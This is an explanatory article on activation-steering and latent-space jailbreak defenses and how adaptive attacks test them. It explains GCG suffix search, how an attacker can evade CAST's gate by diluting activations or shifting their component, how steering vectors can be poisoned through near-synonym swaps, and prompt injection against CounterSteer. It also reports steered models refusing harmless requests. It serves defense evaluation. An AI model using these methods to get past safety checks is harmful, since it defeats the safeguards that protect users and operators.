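# Adaptive Attacks on Activation Steering and Other Latent-Space Jailbreak Defenses

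## What are steering and latent-space defenses, and when is an attack on them adaptive?

A large language model is a neural network that predicts the next piece of a text. Developers train chat models to help with ordinary requests and refuse harmful ones. A jailbreak is an input that gets a harmful answer from such a model anyway. To defend against jailbreaks, a developer can retrain the model, filter its inputs and outputs, or edit its calculations as it runs, without changing its weights (the numbers learned in training). Activation steering edits the calculations by adding a vector at a chosen point inside the network to make refusal more likely. It is one kind of latent-space defense, meaning a defense that reads or edits the numbers a model computes internally.

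These defenses take little compute because they require no retraining, and several have impressive published results. Those results are stronger evidence if the attacker in the test knew about the edit.

### From tokens to activations

A model reads text as tokens, which are words or fragments of words from a fixed vocabulary. It turns each token into a vector, the token's embedding, and passes these vectors through a stack of layers. Every layer has two parts. The attention part mixes in information from earlier tokens, and the multilayer perceptron (MLP), a small network, processes each token's vector separately. Neither part overwrites the vector it receives. Each computes something and adds it on:

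$$\tilde{h}_i^{(l)} = h_i^{(l)} + \mathrm{Attn}^{(l)}(h_{1:i}^{(l)}), \qquad h_i^{(l+1)} = \tilde{h}_i^{(l)} + \mathrm{MLP}^{(l)}(\tilde{h}_i^{(l)})$$

Here $i$ numbers the tokens and $l$ the layers. The running sum is called the residual stream, and its value for one token at one layer is an activation, written $h$. Meta's Llama 3.1 8B has 32 layers, and each activation is a list of 4,096 numbers. After the last layer, the model converts the final token's activation into probabilities for the next token, picks a token, appends it to the text and starts again.

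Each layer adds its output to a running sum, so a vector added at layer 15 stays in the sum and reaches every later layer. This is why steering can work with one line of arithmetic. The choice of token also matters. Chat software wraps the user's message in a template, which puts a few tokens between the end of the message and the start of the answer. The activations at these tokens can draw on the whole request, so they are a good place to look for signs of how the model will respond.

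### The refusal direction

Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024), in *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, searched those positions for one vector that governs whether a model refuses. They ran each model on 128 harmful and 128 harmless instructions, averaged the activations within each group, and subtracted one average from the other:

$$r = \mathrm{mean}(h \text{ on harmful prompts}) - \mathrm{mean}(h \text{ on harmless prompts})$$

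This gives one candidate for each template position at each layer. The team then used 32 more instructions of each kind to pick the candidate that best produced refusal when added and best prevented it when removed, with little other change in behavior.

Adding $r$ means $h' = h + r$, at the layer that $r$ came from and for every token. This made the models refuse harmless requests. Google's Gemma 7B, for example, would not list the health benefits of yoga because the information could be dangerous. Removing $r$ means $h' = h - \hat{r}\hat{r}^\top h$, where $\hat{r}$ is $r$ scaled to length one. This subtracts the component of $h$ along $\hat{r}$, so none of it remains. Arditi and colleagues did this at every layer and token, which sharply reduced refusals on 100 harmful requests that the unmodified models almost always refuse. The pattern held in 13 open chat models with 1.8 to 72 billion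 parameters.

So an attacker who holds the weights can delete the same vector that a defender who operates the model can add. Prompt text can also change the activation's component along $r$. When the team appended a string of optimized tokens to harmful requests to a small model, Qwen 1.8B, this component fell to about the level of harmless requests. The team acknowledges that this is one suffix on one model, but the result is directly relevant to any defense that depends on the component.

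The method still works on newer models. Cheng, Wiegreffe and Manocha (2026), in *What Drives Representation Steering?*, computed the same difference of means for Gemma 2 2B, Llama 3.2 3B and Qwen 3 8B and used it to switch refusal on and off. Later work challenges the idea that refusal has a single direction. *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models than a Single Direction* (2026) compares 11 categories of refusal and finds a distinct direction for each, with some refusal components surviving ablation (the removal just described). *Minionese* (2026), a benchmark of safety across languages, summarizes other findings that whole families of directions can mediate refusal and that a model's representation of harmfulness is separable from its representation of refusal. Arditi and colleagues called their result an existence proof and left open what the direction means. It is safest to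 treat $r$ as a direction that can control refusal but may not be the only one.

### Four forms of run-time defense

Published defenses differ in when they edit an activation and by how much. They can be written in four forms, where $h$ is the activation before the edit, $h'$ is the activation after it, and $\alpha$ is the strength of the edit.

1. Always-on addition: $h' = h + \alpha r$. The aim is more refusal on every input, with no need to recognize which inputs are harmful.
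2. Gated addition: $h' = h + g(h)\,\alpha r$, where the harmfulness gate $g(h)$ is 1 if the activation passes a test and 0 if not. The aim is to refuse harmful prompts and leave the rest alone.
3. An edit computed from the input: $h' = h + s(h)$, where $s(h)$ is a vector that varies with the activation. The aim is to fit the push to the prompt instead of switching a fixed push on or off.
4. Clamping or removing a component: $h' = h + \max(0,\ \tau - \hat{v}^\top h)\,\hat{v}$ keeps the component along a direction $\hat{v}$ from dropping below a floor $\tau$, and $h' = h - \hat{v}\hat{v}^\top h$ deletes it. The aim is to keep the activation inside a range that the defender regards as safe.

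Adding a refusal vector on every prompt can make a model refuse harmless requests. When Lee, Padhi and colleagues (2024) did this to a small Qwen model in *Programming Refusal with Conditional Activation Steering*, it declined to name two countries that use the euro. Lowering the strength doesn't fully solve the problem, since a weak push may do nothing and a strong one can make the output incoherent.

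*Programming Refusal with Conditional Activation Steering* adds a refusal vector only when the model's activations indicate a harmful prompt. The method extracts a condition vector $c$ from contrasting harmful and harmless prompts, projects the activation onto it, and measures the cosine similarity (how closely two vectors point the same way) between the activation and its projection. If the similarity falls on the harmful side of a threshold $\theta$, the method adds the refusal vector from then on. On 450 harmful test prompts, this raised the refusal rate of Hermes 2 Pro, a model with little safety training, from 19.3% to 83.3%, while refusals on 500 harmless prompts rose only from 1.0% to 2.4%. On Qwen 1.5, the harmful figure rose from 45.8% to 90.7% and the harmless one from 0 to 2.2%. These are good results for a method that leaves the weights unchanged, but they come from benchmark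 prompts, not prompts written to evade the harmfulness check.

Other methods vary the steering strength with the input. *AlphaSteer* (2025) learns a matrix $\Delta$ and sets $s(h) = \Delta h$. A training constraint makes $\Delta$ map harmless activations to roughly zero, which leaves them almost unchanged, and harmful ones to roughly $r$. *AdaSteer* (2025) uses two directions, one for refusal and one for harmfulness. According to *PatchBench* (2026), it locates each prompt along both directions and computes two strengths, each a linear function of one position. *AdaSteer* reports better results than its baselines on Llama 3.1, Gemma 2 and Qwen 2.5.

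Wang, Wang and Zhang (2024), in *Steering Away from Harm*, work with vision-language models, which take images as well as text. Their defense, ASTRA, subtracts a direction tied to jailbreaks in proportion to how strongly the activation already points that way. Leaving aside a centering step, the edit is

$$h' = h - \alpha \max(\hat{v}^\top h,\ 0)\,\hat{v}$$

At $\alpha = 1$ this only deletes the positive part of the component, so an edit computed from the input can amount to plain removal.

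Activation capping, from *The Assistant Axis* (2026), is the clearest recent case of clamping. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) describes the assistant axis as the mean difference between a model's default assistant persona and its other personas. Capping stops the activation from drifting too far from the assistant end of this axis, and *The Assistant Axis* tested it against jailbreaks that ask the model to play a character. Capping Qwen 3 32B and Llama 3.3 70B along a related direction instead was less effective against the jailbreaks and reduced the models' general ability more.

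### How GCG searches, and what a success rate counts

Testing these defenses requires a way to produce jailbreaks in quantity, and the standard tool since 2023 has been Greedy Coordinate Gradient (GCG). *Universal and Transferable Adversarial Attacks on Aligned Language Models* (Zou, Wang and colleagues, 2023) introduced it. GCG is a white-box method, meaning it needs the model's weights and gradients (a black-box attacker sees only inputs and outputs). It leaves the harmful request unchanged and searches for a suffix, a string of extra tokens to put after the request.

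Zou and colleagues search for a suffix that makes the model likely to open its reply by agreeing to the request, since a model that starts by agreeing tends to carry on. The loss is the negative logarithm of the probability of that opening, so a lower loss means a jailbreak is more likely. In each round, the gradient of the loss gives a rough estimate, for every position in the suffix, of which replacement tokens would lower the loss most. The program draws a random batch of single-token swaps from this shortlist, runs the model to get the exact loss for each, and keeps the best one. The shortlist is necessary because tokens are discrete, so they can't be adjusted slightly the way pixels can, and trying every swap would take too much computation.

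GCG got Vicuna-7B, an open model, to produce harmful behavior for 99 of 100 requests. Suffixes optimized on open models also worked on commercial models that the researchers could not inspect, with success rates of up to 84% on GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 and 2.1% on Claude. All of these models are long out of date, but researchers still use GCG as a standard of comparison.

Figures like these are attack success rates (ASR), the share of harmful requests for which the attack obtains a harmful answer. Papers on defenses often report the complement, the defense success rate. Early work judged harmfulness crudely. *Baseline Defenses for Adversarial Attacks Against Aligned Language Models* (2023) follows Zou and colleagues in counting an attack as successful if the reply contains none of a list of phrases such as "I'm sorry" or "illegal". That rule counts gibberish as a success and a detailed harmful answer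 that contains the word "illegal" as a failure. Later papers mostly use a second model as the judge, but the ASR can still depend heavily on the test set-up. When Arditi and colleagues removed the refusal direction from the weights of Llama-2 7B, the ASR was 22.6% with the model's default system prompt (the standing instructions that precede the conversation) and 79.9% without it.

### Adaptive and defense-unaware attacks

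Suppose a team runs GCG against an unsteered model, then tries the resulting suffixes on the same model with steering switched on. Most of them fail, and the team reports a low ASR. This is a defense-unaware attack. It shows that steering disrupts those particular suffixes, but gives little idea of what would happen if GCG had optimized suffixes against the steered model from the start.

An attack of the second sort is adaptive. Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018), in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, define an adaptive attack as one constructed after the defense is completely specified, using knowledge of the defense and limited only by the threat model (the stated assumptions about what the attacker knows and can do). The attack can use ordinary tools. According to *Advances in adversarial attacks and defenses in computer vision* (2021), an attack is adaptive because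 its objective is to beat a specific defense. GCG can therefore be adaptive or non-adaptive, depending on which model it runs against and which loss it minimizes. *AdaSteer* and Wang and colleagues also call their steering "adaptive", but they mean that the defense adjusts to the input, which is unrelated to whether anyone has attacked it adaptively.

Earlier research on image classifiers shows why the distinction matters. An adversarial example is an image with changes too small to notice that make a classifier give the wrong label. A defense should keep the classifier accurate on such images. Athalye and colleagues examined nine defenses from a single 2018 conference, all of which were claimed to withstand an attacker with full access. Seven relied on gradient masking, which makes gradients useless to the attacker without removing the inputs that defeat the defense. New attacks broke six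 of the seven completely and one partly.

One of the seven, thermometer encoding, replaced each continuous pixel value with a row of zeros and ones. Its designers reported 50% accuracy under attack on a standard set of small photographs. Athalye and colleagues used a smooth approximation of the encoding to compute gradients, and accuracy fell to 0% for image changes of the same size. The designers had also reported 80% accuracy when they combined the encoding with adversarial training, which means training the classifier on adversarial examples. That fell to 30%. Not every defense failed, since adversarial training alone kept 47% accuracy, in line with what its designers had claimed.

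Defense papers then began to include adaptive attacks routinely, but this was not enough. In *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020) attacked 13 newer defenses and lowered the accuracy of every one, although the designers of almost all of them had run their own adaptive evaluations. One defense's accuracy fell from a claimed 50.0% to 0.16%. Designers had often reused an attack that had beaten an earlier defense without rethinking it for the new one. Tramèr and colleagues also noted that attacks transferred from another model typically succeed less than half the time, so they can rarely disprove a claim of robustness below about 50%. The same caution applies to the defense-unaware tests that steering papers run.

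The case closest to a harmfulness gate was a detector that added random noise to each image, measured how much the classifier's internal scores moved, and rejected the image if they moved suspiciously. It reportedly caught 71.4% of attacks. Tramèr and colleagues then searched for images whose scores matched those of a genuine picture from another class, rather than settling for any wrong label. Detection dropped to 17%, and to 0% once they also averaged over the noise. A gate on activations also applies a threshold to internal numbers, and an attacker can likewise try to match the numbers that a harmless prompt produces. Text may not give the attacker enough freedom to do so, because tokens can't be varied smoothly as pixels can. The image results therefore serve more as a warning about test methods than as a forecast for language models.

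However, Wang and colleagues made a direct measurement for steering. They tested ASTRA against images they had optimized on the undefended model, and then against images optimized on the defended model by an attacker who knew the weights, the steering vector and its strength. The ranges below cover four limits on how much the attacker may change the image.

| Model | ASR, no defense | ASR with ASTRA, defense-unaware attack | ASR with ASTRA, adaptive attack |
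|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2-VL | 67–76% | 5–18% | 58–69% |
| MiniGPT-4 | 45–54% | 9–15% | 14–25% |

Under adaptive attack, ASTRA keeps most of its protection on MiniGPT-4 but loses almost all of it on Qwen2-VL, where it looks excellent against non-adaptive attacks. Wang and colleagues conclude that ASTRA gives robust protection "in most cases", which is reasonable for MiniGPT-4 but generous for jailbreaks on Qwen2-VL.

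## What does each kind of attacker know and control?

Wang and colleagues tested ASTRA with two attackers, one who ignored the defense and one who knew all of it. Real attackers can fall anywhere between those two, or beyond them. It matters what they can see, what they can change, and which system they get to practice on. Ordered from least access to most, the levels are:

1. Prompts made for another model, or for the same model without its defense. The attacker sends them and hopes that they still work. Anyone can do this, since researchers publish jailbreak prompts in bulk.
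2. Text queries to the defended model. The attacker reads each reply and rewrites the next prompt accordingly. Every customer of a hosted chatbot has this access, at least until the provider notices and closes the account.
3. Text queries plus numbers. The service also returns logits (the raw scores that a model turns into next-token probabilities) or the score of a harmfulness gate. Some commercial interfaces give token probabilities to developers. A gate score would more likely get out through a moderation field or a debugging tool that somebody forgot to switch off.
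4. White-box access to the model but not the defense. This describes a customer of a company that runs a public model, such as Llama or Qwen, with a private steering vector. The customer can download the same weights and compute gradients, but has to guess the vector, the layer and the threshold.
5. White-box access to both. The attacker also has the vector, its strength and any thresholds. Insiders have this, and so does everyone else once a developer publishes the defense with its code and data.
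6. The power to edit activations. Anyone who runs the model on their own hardware has it.

An attacker who sees only text learns that two prompts were both refused, but one who sees logits can tell which came closer to getting a compliant reply, keep that prompt, and improve it in small steps. A gate score similarly shows how far each prompt is from the gate's threshold.

### A "direct" attack on the wrong system

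An attack's name does not always show its level. For example, *Steering Language Model Refusal with Sparse Autoencoders* (O'Brien, Majercak et al., 2024) steered Phi-3 Mini, a small Microsoft model, through a sparse autoencoder. This network rewrites an activation as a long list of numbers, nearly all of them zero, and then rebuilds the activation from the list. Each entry, called a feature, ideally tracks one recognizable thing in the text.

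The team trained the autoencoder on activations from the sixth layer. It had 24,576 features, of which 32 could be active for any one token. To find features that control refusal, the team gave the model a single harmful request, for a manual on making a Molotov cocktail, and noted which features were active while it refused. They then amplified each candidate on 250 other prompts and kept the one with the strongest and most consistent effect.

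Steering meant holding that feature at a fixed value $c$. Write $z(h)$ for the value the feature would otherwise have had, and $d$ for the vector that the autoencoder uses to put the feature back into the activation. The team also added back whatever the autoencoder had failed to rebuild, so the whole edit comes to

$$h' = h + (c - z(h))\,d$$

For most tokens the feature is zero, so this adds the fixed vector $c\,d$. There is no gate, so harmless prompts are steered too. With $c = 12$, the model refused 96.0% of unsafe prompts on Wild Guard, a benchmark that includes adversarial prompts, up from 58.3%. It also refused 68.4% of safe prompts, up from 6.0%, and its accuracy on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, fell from 68.8% to 36.0%.

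Steering looked far better against GCG. O'Brien and colleagues held two features at milder values and tested two sets of suffixes. For "GCG Transfer" suffixes, which came from Llama 2 and Vicuna models, ASR fell from 25.9% to 1.5% at the strongest of three settings. For "GCG Direct" suffixes, it fell from 53.8% to 3.3%. MMLU accuracy dropped by only seven points, and they concluded that steering refusal features is an effective countermeasure to GCG.

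The team generated the Direct suffixes by running GCG on Phi-3 Mini with steering switched off. The attack used the target model's gradients, as the team says, but the search did not include the clamp, so it is defense-unaware, at the same level as the Transfer attack. The team attributes the low ASR to clamped features resisting suppression by the suffix. That is plausible, because no suffix can lower a feature whose value is fixed. But a search against the steered model could still have found suffixes that work through other features or later layers, so the 3.3% is best read as a minimum.

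Another result in the same paper hints that the true figure might be much higher. O'Brien and colleagues also ran PAIR, in which a second language model repeatedly rewrites a harmful request based on the target's replies. Clamping one feature at 6 lowered PAIR's average ASR only from 91% to 82%. The two results aren't directly comparable, because the GCG test clamped two features and used different requests and a different judge.

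### Weak access to the right system

*Steering Externalities* (Xiong, He and colleagues, 2026) defines a black-box attacker much more carefully. The target is the steered model, meaning the weights together with a fixed steering vector that the developer controls. The attacker cannot see or change the vector, cannot observe activations, and learns only from the model's text output. Xiong's team steered models toward ordinary goals, such as complying more readily or writing valid JSON (a structured data format), rather than as a defense, and found that this made jailbreaks easier. But their definition works just as well for a model steered toward refusal.

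The black-box attacker is nominally weaker than the one behind GCG Direct, who had access to every gradient in the model. But each prompt this attacker tries goes through the steering, so each reply reveals something about what gets past it. To judge whether steering works, I would put more weight on a modest query attack against the steered model than on an excellent gradient attack against the unsteered one.

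Xiong and colleagues call their attacks adaptive because the prompts change in response to the model's replies. The attacker doesn't have to know that any steering exists, so these attacks are not adaptive in Athalye and colleagues' sense. To interpret "adaptive", as with "direct", a reader needs to know which system the attacker searched against and what the attacker knew about it.

### Why run white-box tests if the attacker can delete the defense?

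No steering defense protects a model from the person running it. A steering step is usually a few lines of code, and whoever runs an open-weight model can remove them or go further and delete the refusal direction itself. Neither requires an adversarial suffix. *Adaptive Probe-based Steering for Robust LLM Jailbreaking* (2026) reports breaking *AdaSteer* by editing activations. It argues that steering is in effect an adapter (a small add-on to the weights), so steering is unlikely to resist such an attacker better than fine-tuning does.

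White-box tests still matter for hosted services, where outsiders can't remove the defense, because they approximate the worst case and because attackers can practice on a copy. If a company runs a public model with steering, an attacker can download the model, add their own version of the steering, optimize prompts against it, and send the company only the finished prompts. Zou and colleagues' suffixes sometimes worked on commercial models quite different from the ones they were optimized on. Prompts optimized on a copy with the same weights should transfer better, although they may still fail if the company's steering vector or threshold differs.

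*Revisiting JBShield* (2026) assumes an attacker with full knowledge of JBShield, a defense that looks for certain concepts in a model's activations. The attacker has the model's weights, activations and gradients, along with JBShield's stored activations, concept directions and detection thresholds, and may rewrite GCG's objective to target them. The attacker may not change the model's weights or the data used to calibrate the defense. This is the right worst case to assume for a hosted model.

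Full knowledge matters differently in prompt injection, where an attacker plants instructions in a web page or email for an AI agent to read. The person running the model is the victim and doesn't want to delete the defense. The attacker may know every parameter in the system but control only the planted text.

### Does it help to keep the vector secret?

*CounterSteer* (Russinovich, 2026) provides the best evidence on this, though for prompt injection rather than jailbreaks. The defense takes a fixed direction that represents treating text as an instruction to follow, and subtracts it from the activations of every token that a tool returns to the agent. It has no gate, and it rescales each edited activation to its original length.

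Russinovich tested the defense on gpt-oss-20b, an open-weight OpenAI model, with attackers who knew progressively more. One could only try different wordings and look at the output. Another had the public weights and the published method but not the vector, so they rebuilt it. The rebuilt vector had a cosine similarity of 0.974 to 0.977 with the real one, where 1 would mean the same direction. GCG suffixes optimized on this copy succeeded in 0 of 12 cases on both the copy and the real system, compared with 5 of 12 with no defense. The last attacker had the exact vector and strength. Their suffixes succeeded in 2 of 52 cases, compared with 22 of 52 for the same suffixes on the undefended model.

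So the defense didn't depend on secrecy in these tests, and secrecy wouldn't have lasted anyway. But the results are limited evidence, since zero successes out of 12 is compatible with a true success rate of almost a quarter. The GCG attack also looks weak, because on the undefended model its suffixes did no better than planted instructions with no suffix, which succeeded in 26 of 52 cases. The rebuilding attacker had an easy task, because the released pipeline always draws the same samples from a released dataset. Russinovich describes this as a test of rebuilding from the recipe and says it doesn't show what would happen if the defender kept the fitting data private.

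In Russinovich's tests, the attacker with the least access did the most damage. A search over 24 wordings, with no gradients and no vector, changed the arguments of the agent's legitimate tool calls in 13 of 18 cases. Gradient attacks on the same weakness never beat plain planted instructions, which he attributes to the limits of the attack. In principle, an attacker with the vector can do everything that one without it can, so a weaker white-box result means the white-box attack was poor. A careful evaluation therefore also runs simpler attacks and reports the strongest result. His tests cover text-only feedback and gradients but leave out the attacker who sees logits.

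There is a reasonable case for secrecy, since it takes the provider no effort and an attacker who must guess has to work harder. A provider can also replace a vector much faster than it can retrain a model. Lee and colleagues say that most of their steering experiments take under an hour to reproduce. Occasionally changing the layer or threshold could spoil prompts tuned to the old settings. Attackers do benefit from knowing more about the defense, as the ASTRA tests on Qwen2-VL showed. *Steering Beyond the Support* (2026) breaks this down further for a defense that computes its push from a learned function of the activation. On a 7-billion-parameter Mistral model, the attack success rate was 7.1% for an attack that ignored the steering, 12.6% when GCG ran with the steering on, and 15.5% when the attacker could also read the learned function and search for suffixes that were hard for it to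 correct.

A steering vector makes a poor secret. Cryptographers assume that an attacker knows everything about a system except the key, and this works because the key is random. A refusal vector is instead measured from the model, and Arditi and colleagues needed only a few hundred prompts to do it. If the weights are public, an attacker who takes the same measurement should get a similar vector, even if the match is looser than Russinovich's 0.97. Replacing the vector with a newly fitted one wouldn't help much either, because the new one would point in nearly the same direction.

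An attacker has slightly more to work out when the defense uses a gate. Lee and colleagues use a search to choose the layer to check, the threshold, and whether activations above or below it count as harmful. An attacker with the weights can run the same kind of search, and an attacker without them can send prompts and note when the service starts refusing. Neither would find the exact threshold, but an attacker who aims to stay well clear of it doesn't need to.

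A defense can still work when the attacker knows everything about it. *Understanding and Defending VLM Jailbreaks via Jailbreak-Related Representation Shift* (2026) presents JRS-Rem, which removes a jailbreak direction from a vision-language model's activations when the component along it passes a threshold. In the paper's test, the attacker knew the directions, the threshold and the removal rule, and optimized an image patch to produce harmful answers without exceeding the threshold. This reportedly gave only a limited advantage over a patch optimized on the undefended model. Each patch was optimized and scored on the same 100 examples, which should favor the attacker, but the test covered only one kind of attack on one older model, LLaVA-1.5-7B.

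A hosted service has no reason to publish its vector, but it shouldn't count secrecy as part of its protection. Its robustness should be measured against attackers who have the vector, because one leak could invalidate a figure that depends on the vector staying private.

### Attackers who corrupt the vector before anyone uses it

All the attackers so far face a steering vector that no one has tampered with. In *Steering Vectors are an Adversarial Attack Surface*, Aidakhmetov, Crisostomi and colleagues (2026) consider an attacker who tampers with the text used to build the vector. People share steering vectors and the datasets behind them, so a developer may download a vector instead of building one.

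In this scenario, the attacker distributes pairs of example texts, the vector computed from them, a suggested strength, and a certificate that lets the user recompute the vector. The user recomputes it, reads the texts, and checks that the steering has the effect described on the label. All three checks pass, so the user deploys the vector. The certificate proves only that the vector came from those texts, which the attacker has altered.

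The team replaced only 4–6% of the tokens, mostly with near-synonyms, choosing the swaps so that the resulting vector leaned toward the opposite of the refusal direction. They tested vectors advertised for four harmless purposes, such as replying in French or in lowercase, on each of two models, Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.1 8B. With the corrupted vectors, 20–55% of plain harmful requests got a harmful answer, compared with under 11% for clean vectors at the same strength in seven of the eight cases. The advertised behavior was almost unchanged in most cases, so a user who tested only that would not notice the corruption. The attacker needs white-box access to the model while preparing the texts, but never has to send a prompt to the deployed system.

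These were formatting vectors, and the team didn't corrupt a refusal vector. A developer who builds a jailbreak defense would presumably test it on harmful prompts, and a badly corrupted refusal vector would fail that test. The more realistic danger is a second vector. Suppose a service adds a refusal vector $r$ for safety and a downloaded vector $v$ for style:

$$h' = h + \alpha r + \beta v$$

If $v$ contains a hidden component opposite to $r$, it cancels part of the defense, and tests of the refusal vector alone would not reveal this. Aidakhmetov and colleagues found that deleting the downloaded vector's component along the refusal direction closed about 82% of the gap in ASR without harming the advertised behavior. This would not work for a downloaded refusal vector, which needs that component to function, so developers would do better to compute that vector from text they chose themselves.

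### Who has tested what

Lee and colleagues' main experiments with conditional activation steering (CAST) included no jailbreaks, but other teams tested it against them when they used CAST as a baseline. *AdaSteer* ran CAST and three other steering defenses, Jailbreak Antidote, Surgical and InferAligner, against seven published jailbreak methods. CAST's average defense success rate was 42.0% on Qwen 2.5, compared with 41.4% with no defense, and 34.1% on Gemma 2, compared with 30.3%. CAST did help on Llama 3.1, where it blocked every prompt from two of the methods. No attacker in these tests had to know anything about CAST to get past it.

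Tests by developers of rival defenses have their own problems. *Closing the Activation-Cone Blind Spot* (2026) compares an always-on refusal vector, CAST and *AlphaSteer* on fixed sets of 20 or 40 prompts per attack type. Its version of CAST checks how similar an activation is to a benign reference instead of using Lee and colleagues' condition vector. It also injects every vector at the layer used in *AlphaSteer*'s settings, without trying others. A poor score for CAST could therefore partly reflect the set-up.

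The newest defenses in the table below have faced much stronger attackers, but the defenses' own designers ran those attacks. Tramèr and colleagues' experience with image classifiers is a reason to wait for outside tests. A dash marks a defense with no outside test to report.

| Defense | Strongest attacker in its own paper | Tests since by other teams |
|---|---|---|
| CAST (Lee and colleagues) | No jailbreak attacker in the main experiments | *AdaSteer* and *AlphaSteer*, with published jailbreak methods; *Closing the Activation-Cone Blind Spot*, with fixed prompt sets |
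| Clamped autoencoder features (O'Brien and colleagues) | Text queries with PAIR and with Crescendo, which escalates over several turns; the GCG suffixes came from unsteered models | — |
| ASTRA (Wang and colleagues) | White-box access to model and defense | — |
| *AdaSteer* | Seven published jailbreak methods, including GCG, with none aimed at the defense in the main experiments | *Adaptive Probe-based Steering for Robust LLM Jailbreaking*, with activation editing |
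| *AlphaSteer* | Published jailbreak methods, including AutoDAN and PAIR | *Closing the Activation-Cone Blind Spot*, with fixed prompt sets |
| Learned steering field (*Steering Beyond the Support*) | White-box access to model and defense | — |
| JRS-Rem (*Understanding and Defending VLM Jailbreaks via Jailbreak-Related Representation Shift*) | White-box access to model and defense | — |
| CounterSteer, against prompt injection (Russinovich) | White-box access to model and defense, plus text queries | — |

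## Can an attacker keep the harmfulness gate from firing?

If an attacker writes a harmful prompt that the harmfulness gate misses, the model answers without steering, however strong the refusal vector is. The same prompt must still get a harmful answer from the unsteered model. The difficulty depends on what the gate measures and on whether evading it makes that answer harder to get.

### How CAST decides whether to steer

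To build CAST's gate, Lee and colleagues had a language model write 90 prompts for each of 45 categories of harm, 4,050 in all, and paired each prompt with a random harmless instruction. At each layer, they averaged every prompt's activations over its tokens, subtracted the overall mean, and used principal component analysis to find the direction along which these averages vary most. That direction is the layer's condition vector $c$.

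The search sets the layer, the threshold, and whether the gate fires above or below that threshold. It keeps the combination with the best F1 score, which drops when the gate misses harmful prompts or fires on harmless ones. The chosen settings vary a lot between models. On Hermes 2 Pro, the gate reads layer 7 and fires when the similarity is below 0.048. On Zephyr Beta, another small open model, it reads layer 2 and fires when the similarity is above 0.558.

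CAST runs this check once, as the model first processes the prompt. If the gate doesn't fire then, CAST never checks again, even if the answer turns out to be harmful. The attacker therefore only has to control the score from that one check.

### What the similarity score measures

The score is the cosine similarity between the activation $h$ and its projection onto $c$, and it simplifies:

$$\mathrm{proj}_c h = \frac{c\cdot h}{|c|^2}\,c, \qquad \cos(h,\ \mathrm{proj}_c h) = \frac{(c\cdot h)^2/|c|^2}{|h|\cdot|c\cdot h|/|c|} = \frac{|c\cdot h|}{|h|\,|c|}$$

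In words, it is the size of the activation's component along $c$, divided by the activation's length. It runs from 0 to 1.

Because of the absolute value, a component of −3 along $c$ gives the same score as a component of +3, although the two activations point in opposite directions. This probably explains why CAST's gate for harmful prompts fires below its threshold, rather than above it, in three of the seven models. Lee and colleagues subtract the mean when they compute $c$, but the gate's formula uses $h$ as it is, so every activation carries a shared offset. If harmless prompts average −5 along $c$ and harmful ones −3, the harmful prompts are further toward the harmful end but get the lower score.

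Because the score is the activation's component along $c$ divided by the activation's length, an attacker can also lower it by lengthening the activation in directions perpendicular to $c$. Suppose the gate fires above 0.25 and an activation has length 10 and a component of 3 along $c$. The score is 0.30, so the gate fires. If extra text pushes the activation in perpendicular directions until its length is 13, the score falls to 0.23 and the gate doesn't fire, even though the component along $c$ is still 3. Any length above 12 would do. Scaling up the whole activation would not help, because the component along $c$ would grow in proportion.

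On a model where the gate fires below its threshold, diluting the activation makes the gate more likely to fire, because it lowers the score. The attacker instead needs a larger component along $c$, either positive or negative. With Hermes 2 Pro's threshold of 0.048 and an activation of length 10, a component of 0.48 is enough.

These calculations make evasion look easier than it is, because an attacker who controls only text can't set an activation's length at will. The formula is also approximate, since the working version of CAST passes the projection through tanh, which compresses large values. The gate's yes-or-no output has no useful gradient, but the score behind it varies smoothly, so an attacker with the weights can optimize against the score instead. Prompt length may offer an easier way to evade the gate. Lee and colleagues caution that averaging over all tokens could make the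 vector partly a measure of prompt length, and jailbreaks are often much longer than the requests they disguise.

### Why not make the gate more sensitive?

A defender can answer evasion by moving the threshold so that the gate fires more readily, but then it fires on more harmless prompts too. Lee and colleagues' refusal rates show what the gate gains and loses compared with adding the refusal vector to everything:

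| Model | Harmful prompts refused: no steering / always-on / gated | Harmless prompts refused: no steering / always-on / gated |
|---|---|---|
| Hermes 2 Pro | 19.3% / 98.0% / 83.3% | 1.0% / 91.8% / 2.4% |
| Zephyr Beta | 35.8% / 99.3% / 88.2% | 0.2% / 94.8% / 6.8% |
| Danube 3 | 46.2% / 77.1% / 69.8% | 0.6% / 46.0% / 1.8% |

The gate makes steering usable, because without it the chatbot would refuse nine in ten harmless requests. On Hermes 2 Pro, the gate also lowers the refusal rate on harmful prompts by about 15 points. This suggests that it missed roughly one in seven harmful prompts that the refusal vector would have stopped, even though these were plain requests not written to evade it.

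Catching those misses would mean refusing many more harmless messages. If a service receives a million messages a day and 1,000 of them are harmful, each extra percentage point of detection stops 10 harmful messages, while each extra point of false alarms refuses about 10,000 harmless ones. An operator will therefore tend to set the threshold close to where harmful prompts normally score, so a disguised prompt's score doesn't have to shift far to cross it.

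A service with a narrow purpose can do better by reversing the comparison, as Lee and colleagues also did, so that the model refuses everything except one permitted topic, such as health. An attacker then has to make a harmful request resemble a health question, which is harder than making it look unlike a known harm. The reversed gate also refused prompts from four categories that the team had not used to build it. It worked best when the permitted topic was very different from the others, and it is no use for a general assistant.

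CAST can also combine several condition vectors and refuse if any one of them matches, so an attacker has to evade every condition at once. JBShield, a 2025 defense, instead requires all of its conditions to match.

### JBShield joins two scores with AND

*JBShield* (Zhang, Zhai and colleagues, 2025) argues that models still detect the harm in a jailbreak prompt, but that the prompt also activates something that makes them comply. The defense checks for both, using a "toxic" direction $v_t$, which separates harmful from harmless prompts, and a "jailbreak" direction $v_j$, which separates jailbreaks from plain harmful requests. Each direction comes from 30 prompts of each kind, at the layer where the two kinds' activations are least similar.

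For a new prompt, JBShield takes the last token's activation at each of the two layers, subtracts a reference average, and compares the result with the direction:

$$s_t = \cos(h - \bar{h}_{\text{harmless}},\ v_t), \qquad s_j = \cos(h - \bar{h}_{\text{harmful}},\ v_j)$$

Subtracting the average removes the shared offset that CAST leaves in. JBShield flags the prompt as a jailbreak only if both $s_t \ge T_t$ and $s_j \ge T_j$. The thresholds are the values that maximize the detection rate minus the false-alarm rate on the calibration prompts.

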